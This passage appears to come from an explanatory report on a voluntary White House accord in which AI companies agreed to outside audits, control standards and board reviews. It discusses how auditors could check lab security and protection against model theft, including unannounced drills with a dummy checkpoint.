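Auditors could examine private tools without revealing them to thieves. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, but the White House is considering making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

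The companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are to hire outside auditors by 31 December. They have also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The auditors may therefore be in place before anyone has settled what they should measure. It is also unclear whether they will examine intrusion detection, because "model safety" could mean only how a model behaves or could also include whether someone can steal it.

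According to the draft overlay, assessors who know supercomputers will produce better results, but few general auditors have that experience. Large accounting firms already see a market for these audits. EY, which sells audits, published advice on the accord in November, *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026).

A conventional audit may also miss security problems. Guo and Tomlinson point out that auditors traditionally examine a system at one moment, while AI data centers change constantly and need automatic records of every access to data. An auditor who reviews policies in March would learn little about how the night shift handles an alert in June. The auditor could better check this by running an unannounced drill with a dummy checkpoint and publishing the response time.
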